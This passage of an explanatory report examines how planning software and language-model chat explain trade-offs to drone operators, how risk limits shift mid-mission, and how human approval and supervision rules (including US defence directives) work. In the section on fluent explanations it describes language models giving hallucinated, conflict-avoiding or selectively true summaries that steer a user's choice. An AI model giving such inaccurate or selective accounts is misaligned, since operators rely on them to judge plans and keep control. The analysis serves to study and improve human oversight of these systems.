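The difference in points is not significant, and the scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 1.8. People rated the chat explanations significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions, partly because the system could turn one broad question, such as whether any other goal is possible, into many queries.

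In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (correlation 0.33), but there was no such pattern in the template group. Fouilhé and colleagues interpret this to mean that the chat helps those who use it most. An equally plausible explanation is that more motivated people both asked more questions and tried harder. The comparison between the randomly assigned chat and template groups is better evidence, and it shows little effect on results.

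The researchers also checked 100 of the translated questions by hand, and 91 were right. At that rate, someone who asks 11 questions has about a 65% chance of at least one mistranslation, if errors are independent. In most of the errors, the system either asked for an unnecessary clarification or answered from the earlier conversation instead of running a new calculation. The second kind is more serious, because the user gets an answer the planning software has not computed. The researchers did not measure whether the summaries of conflicts were correct, and they switched off the component that turns newly worded goals into formal ones.

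### Fluent explanations that are wrong or selective

A small change of meaning in translation can reverse an answer. Suppose the reconnaissance operator already requires an acquisition probability of 0.9 and asks, "Can we get survival to 0.9 as well?" The answer is no. If the language model drops "as well", the query becomes whether survival can reach 0.9 at all, and the answer is yes. The planner's computation would be correct, and the reply would sound natural. The chat system of Fouilhé and colleagues reduces this risk by first showing users its interpretation of the question. For an operator, that restatement should list every requirement in force, since a missing one is the hardest to notice.

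Errors can also enter when a language model turns the result back into an explanation. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* warns that language models tend towards hallucination (stating false things), conflict avoidance and oversimplification. All three are damaging in an account of a trade-off. A summary could describe "standoff then close" as producing many more images "at slightly higher risk", when the expected number of lost aircraft almost doubles, from 74 to 145 per 1,000 missions. Conflict avoidance is a particular worry because the operator asked for the explanation to find out about a conflict between objectives.

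A true answer can still steer the user's choice. Eifler and Fouilhé (2025) describe their planning platform in *IPEXCO* and give a sample conversation about three conflicts in the family task. The user asks whether one goal appears in all three, and the language model correctly names the delivery of grandma's groceries. The user then asks whether dropping that goal is enough, and the model's answer is yes. Giving up two other goals, taking a friend to the sports centre and shopping before the parent's own sports session, would also resolve the listed conflicts. A parent who cares more about grandma's groceries might prefer this option, but neither the user nor the model mentions it.

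A list of 224 conflicts is too long for anyone to use, so the software has to select from it. The rule for choosing matters because the shortest correction, though easy to explain, may remove the most important goal. If the software has the user's priorities, it can first show the correction that gives up the least according to them. If it doesn't, it can show several corrections that give up different goals and state how many it has left out.

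None of these studies deliberately gave people a false explanation, so they do not show how often users would catch one, but two results suggest that users might miss it. In the robot experiment, people were about as confident when a plan did not fit their priorities as when it did. In the study of single moves, people trusted explanations more when they contained irrelevant detail. A fluent explanation with many correct details could therefore convince people even if its main comparison was wrong.

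Designers can limit how much depends on the language model's wording. The planning software can insert all the numbers itself, and the screen can show the compared plans in a table beside the text. For a "no" answer, the software can check a certificate of the kind described earlier before the language model words the reply. These measures guard against errors in passing the planner's results to the operator, but the explanation will still be wrong if the planner's probabilities are wrong.

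## Risk and authority during the mission

The survival probability of 0.855 for "standoff then close" describes the mission before take-off. After the first pass, the operator faces one of four situations, and the figure fits none of them:

| Situation after the first pass | Probability of this situation | Chance of ending with an image | Chance of the aircraft returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image obtained, aircraft intact | 0.475 | 1 | 1 |
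| No image, aircraft intact | 0.475 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Image obtained, aircraft lost | 0.025 | 1 | 0 |
| No image, aircraft lost | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

The launch figure is an average over these situations: 0.475 × 1 + 0.475 × 0.8 = 0.855. On almost half of missions, an operator who approved a survival probability of 0.855 will therefore see the aircraft begin a pass with a survival probability of 0.8. The probability is lower because the launch figure also included missions that succeed on the first pass, not because the defences are more dangerous than the planner assumed.

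### Applying the limit a second time

Suppose the operator required a survival probability of at least 0.85 at launch and applies the same limit again after a failed first pass. Always making a close pass at that point no longer meets the limit. The best policy that meets it is to make a close pass with probability 2/3 and a standoff pass otherwise. This gives a survival probability of 0.85 from that point and reduces the chance of getting an image from 0.9 to 0.767. Over the whole mission, the chance of getting an image falls from 0.9275 to about 0.864, and the survival probability rises to about 0.879. Applying the limit again would therefore result in about 63 fewer images and 24 fewer lost aircraft per thousand missions.

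This result is still on the Pareto curve, but it isn't the point the operator chose at launch. It may not last either, because an operator who checks again after the draw will reject a close pass. That leaves "standoff twice", as happens under the limits described earlier that must hold at every stage.

A planner that accounted for the second check in advance could recover some of the lost acquisition. Survival of 0.879 is better than the launch limit requires, so the planner could use the spare risk by flying a close first pass on about 32% of missions. This would raise acquisition to 0.895 and lower survival to 0.85. With the limit applied only at launch, the same survival allows acquisition of 0.931, so the second check would result in 36 fewer images per thousand missions without saving any aircraft.

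### Why the limit changes along the way

In an ordinary MDP with one total reward, a plan that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. This is Bellman's principle, and it holds for weighted sums of objectives. If an image and an aircraft have equal weight, a close pass is the better choice after a failed first pass, whatever happened earlier.

A limit on an average breaks Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example from Haviv (1996). A process has an even chance of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, and the controller cannot change this. Otherwise, the controller chooses between a region that earns $10 per step and one that earns $20. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. The $20 region's share is 10%, but averaging it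 with the uncontrolled region's 20% gives 15%, so the controller must choose the $10 region. If the process had started at the choice, the $20 region would have been allowed.

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal later on if the limit takes account of the branches that did not happen. For a survival limit $L$ at launch, let $q$ be the probability of reaching the present state and $v$ the average survival probability on all the other branches. The limit that applies now is

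$$L' = \frac{L-(1-q)\,v}{q}.$$

For the reconnaissance mission after a failed first pass, $q$ is 0.475 and the other branches contribute 0.475 to the average, so the limit becomes (0.85 − 0.475)/0.475, or about 0.79, which the close pass meets. In Haviv's example the adjustment instead tightens the limit, lowering the permitted share of bad states from 12.5% to 5%.

On an unlikely branch, the adjusted limit can become very loose. In an example from Chong and colleagues, a person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 30%. If the chance of winning the lottery is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan for a winner is to squander the money, because winning is too rare for a winner's time spent broke to affect the average much.

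A survival limit set at launch can permit a much riskier pass later in the mission. Suppose a very low second pass would always obtain the image, but the aircraft would survive it with probability only 0.4. If the survival probability calculated at launch must be at least 0.75, the plan with the highest acquisition probability is a close pass followed, if necessary, by the low pass. Its acquisition probability is 0.98 and its survival probability is 0.752. Only 8% of missions need the second pass, so the survival probability required at that point falls to 0.375, which the low pass meets. Compared with "close twice", the plan gains 8 images per thousand missions and loses 32 more aircraft. An operator who saw only the two launch probabilities would not know that the plan included the low pass.

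It is better to carry forward the exchange rate between aircraft and images than the limit. Chong and colleagues' conditions for an optimal plan include an exchange rate for each constraint, and that rate stays the same in every state the plan can reach. A launch limit of 0.85 implies a rate of about 1.6 aircraft per image. After a failed first pass, choosing a close pass over a standoff pass loses only 0.375 more aircraft per extra image, so the close pass is still worthwhile.

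The problem has causes other than limits. *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (2023) traces it to the variance term when an investor trades average return against variance. The overall variance is not simply the average of the variances that remain at later stages. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009) proves that values stay consistent when they are computed with dynamic risk measures, which link the assessment at each time to later ones. To use these measures, an operator would have to give up the single launch threshold.

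### Keeping the plan or changing it

The argument for keeping the plan is that the operator already accounted for the second pass. If the launch limit is the average loss acceptable across a fleet, "standoff then close" meets it, even counting the missions where the first pass fails. An operator who becomes more cautious on those missions is changing the fleet's policy one flight at a time, perhaps without noticing.

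The opposing argument starts from Shapiro's definition of time consistency, quoted by Chong and colleagues, which says that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Flights that succeeded on their first pass do not make the aircraft now approaching the target any safer. Haviv proposed replacing the limit on the average with one that must hold in every possible course of events. In his example, however, no policy can satisfy this limit, because of the region that the controller cannot avoid.

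Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only the consequences that a decision can still influence. For the aircraft, this could mean a minimum survival probability for each pass. A minimum of 0.8 allows the close pass and forbids the low one, both before and after take-off. Because small risks add up over many passes, a longer mission would need a limit on total risk as well.

New information is a much better reason to change the plan than a drop in the displayed survival probability alone. If the defenders fired on the first pass and are now alert, the probability of surviving a close pass might drop to 0.7. As shown earlier, a standoff pass is then the better choice for an operator who values an image half as much as an aircraft. A display could show the survival probability that the plan predicted for this situation next to the current estimate, so that the operator can see that the mission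 is going as planned if, for example, both are 0.8.

### Recomputing the odds in flight

To show current figures, a program must reanalyse the mission from its present state. In *Successful Swarms* (2023), Gu, Hunt and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Southampton did this for a simulated group of delivery drones. They used continuous-time Markov chains, in which events such as a drop in battery level or a move to the next area happen at random times with given average rates. These models leave a planner no choices, because a fixed rule assigns the deliveries.

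The first model predicts whether one drone will complete its current delivery. It divides the map into rings around the base and the battery charge into four levels, and each ring has its own rate of unexplained failures. The model has at most 113 states, so it can be solved exactly before the mission. During the mission, the program only looks up the answer for the drone's battery level and destination.

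The second model predicts whether the whole group will finish all its deliveries, including those not yet assigned. It grows from about 1,100 states for one drone to 12 billion for five. Computing the exact probability took almost three days for four drones and ran out of memory for five. Gu and colleagues therefore estimate the probability by simulating the model many times. This took less than a second for four drones, and across 100 trials for each group size, no estimate was more than 2% from the exact answer.

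That error matters more than it seems. The test used five deliveries close to the base, where success was very likely. If the true probability of success is 0.95, estimates of 0.93 and 0.97 are both about 2% away but imply failure rates of 7% and 3%. For the reconnaissance operator, estimating a true survival probability of 0.8 as 0.785 would wrongly put the close pass below the adjusted limit of 0.79. The 2% figure also excludes any difference between the model and real drones.

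The operator sees the two predictions as percentages, coloured on a scale from green for likely success to red. A delivery counts as complete even if the drone never returns, so the predictions do not give the chance of losing a drone. A similar display for the reconnaissance mission would show the 0.9 after a failed first pass but not the 0.8.

The models can also predict how changes such as adding a drone or switching off recharging would affect the chance of finishing in time. In one example, Gu and colleagues replace ordinary drones with faster ones and plot the chance of success alongside the number of recharges, so the operator can see a trade-off during the mission. They did not test the display on operators, but planned to study whether people would act on the predictions and whether they need the percentages or only the colours.

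### What the vehicle may decide alone

The close pass in "standoff then close" needs no new approval if the operator knew about it at launch. The approval screen could show that on 475 of 1,000 missions the aircraft will begin a close pass with a 0.8 chance of surviving it. The operator could then accept or forbid that branch while there is still time to think. A set of permitted actions, described earlier, lets the operator do this for many branches at once.

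One simple rule for changing priorities during a mission is to let the vehicle become more cautious on its own but require approval before it takes more risk. But an aircraft that always goes home after a failed first pass gives up 428 images per thousand missions, and another unit may be depending on one of them.

The vehicle could instead ask the operator only when the best choice depends on a value judgement the operator has not yet made. Suppose the operator has said that an image is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 aircraft, and the aircraft revises its estimate of the danger after a failed first pass. If the estimated probability of surviving a close pass is above 0.79, a close pass is better for every value in the range, and the aircraft can proceed without asking. Below 0.71, a standoff pass is better for every value, and the aircraft can switch without asking. Between those figures, the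 choice depends on the exact value of an image, so the aircraft should ask. This rule is only as reliable as the aircraft's estimate of the danger, which may rest on very little evidence mid-mission.

Control can also be shared continuously, by blending the person's commands with the machine's instead of switching between them. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) do this in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control*. Two fixed commands, such as "up" and "right", cannot be blended, so the researchers treat each side's behaviour as a probability distribution over actions and mix the distributions. They learn the person's typical behaviour from simulated sessions. A program then searches for blended behaviour that meets the mission's requirements with a specified probability and otherwise differs as little as possible from what the person would have done. They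 applied the method to a wheelchair and to an uncrewed aircraft that patrols certain regions and avoids enemy aircraft.

A planner can stay close to the operator's commands and still serve the operator's goals poorly. Suppose the operator always orders a close second pass, but the mission requires a 0.85 chance of survival from that point. The blend that overrides the operator least often makes the close pass three times in four and otherwise goes home, which gives a 0.675 chance of an image. Overriding the operator one time in three, with a standoff pass instead, gives 0.767. The designer has to include image acquisition among the requirements to avoid the first result. Cubuktepe and colleagues nevertheless support keeping changes small, citing studies in which people preferred to keep control and were less satisfied when a machine took over, although giving the machine more influence can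 improve accuracy.

### Approval when time is short

If the aircraft must request approval for a second pass, it also needs a default action in case the operator doesn't answer in time. Suppose the operator would always approve the close pass but fails to answer one in five requests in time.

| Default without an answer | Acquisition | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 0.9275 | 0.855 |
| Standoff pass | 0.8895 | 0.869 |
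| Go home | 0.842 | 0.874 |

Going home is a poor default here, even though it looks safe, because another plan with the same survival probability would produce about 35 more images per thousand missions. The difference arises because the operator's missed answers act like a random draw between plans, and going home mixes in "standoff once", which is not a neighbouring corner of the curve. Waiting for an answer also adds risk if the aircraft has to circle within range of the defences. At an added risk of 1% per minute, a five-minute wait removes a third of the safety advantage of a standoff pass over a close one.

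Delays grow when one person supervises several vehicles. If ten aircraft fly "standoff then close" at the same time, the operator can expect four or five requests within a short period. If each takes a minute to answer, the last aircraft waits four or five minutes. Gu and colleagues cite studies in which physiological signs of workload rose with the number of robots and with uncertainty about the situation. They also cite work linking poor awareness of a system's state to difficulty noticing and correcting abnormal behaviour. These findings suggest that approval becomes less reliable when requests are most frequent, but they don't measure how often a busy operator approves a bad plan.

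The delivery-robot experiment in the previous section comes closer to measuring that. Suppose an operator judged plans as accurately as the participants who received explanations, and 10 of every 100 requests were based on the wrong priorities. The operator would approve 2 or 3 of those 10 and refuse about 10 of the 90 good requests, so more than half of all refusals would be mistakes. Without explanations, the operator would approve 5 or 6 bad requests and refuse about 29 good ones. An operator under time pressure may well do worse.

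Over-reliance is hard to detect because an operator who approves every request without checking looks the same as one who checks every request and finds nothing wrong. A unit could tell them apart by occasionally inserting requests with a known fault during training and counting how many the operator refuses.

### Official rules on human judgement

The main United States rule on this subject is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the reconnaissance aircraft, but it would apply to an armed aircraft that used the same planner to apply force. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that neither the 2023 text nor the version it replaced explains what level is appropriate.

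The directive is more specific about the interface. Trained operators must be able to understand it easily, for example because it clearly shows which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must give transparent feedback on the system's status, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A designer could meet all three requirements without showing the operator any probability of success or loss, let alone one that changes during the mission.

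Another provision requires a weapon system to complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

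This text may already be out of date. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The memorandum requires the new version to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

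No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly urged governments to open negotiations at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2026. The statement concerns weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor data, so it too does not cover an aircraft that only takes pictures.

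American targeting doctrine may be moving from human approval towards human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026 that foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, a person starts them at present. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian account of the same report, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. Under this kind of supervision, the system goes ahead unless a person stops it. If the reconnaissance aircraft worked this way and its operator missed one warning in five, it would make the close passes those warnings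 were about, including any the operator would have stopped.
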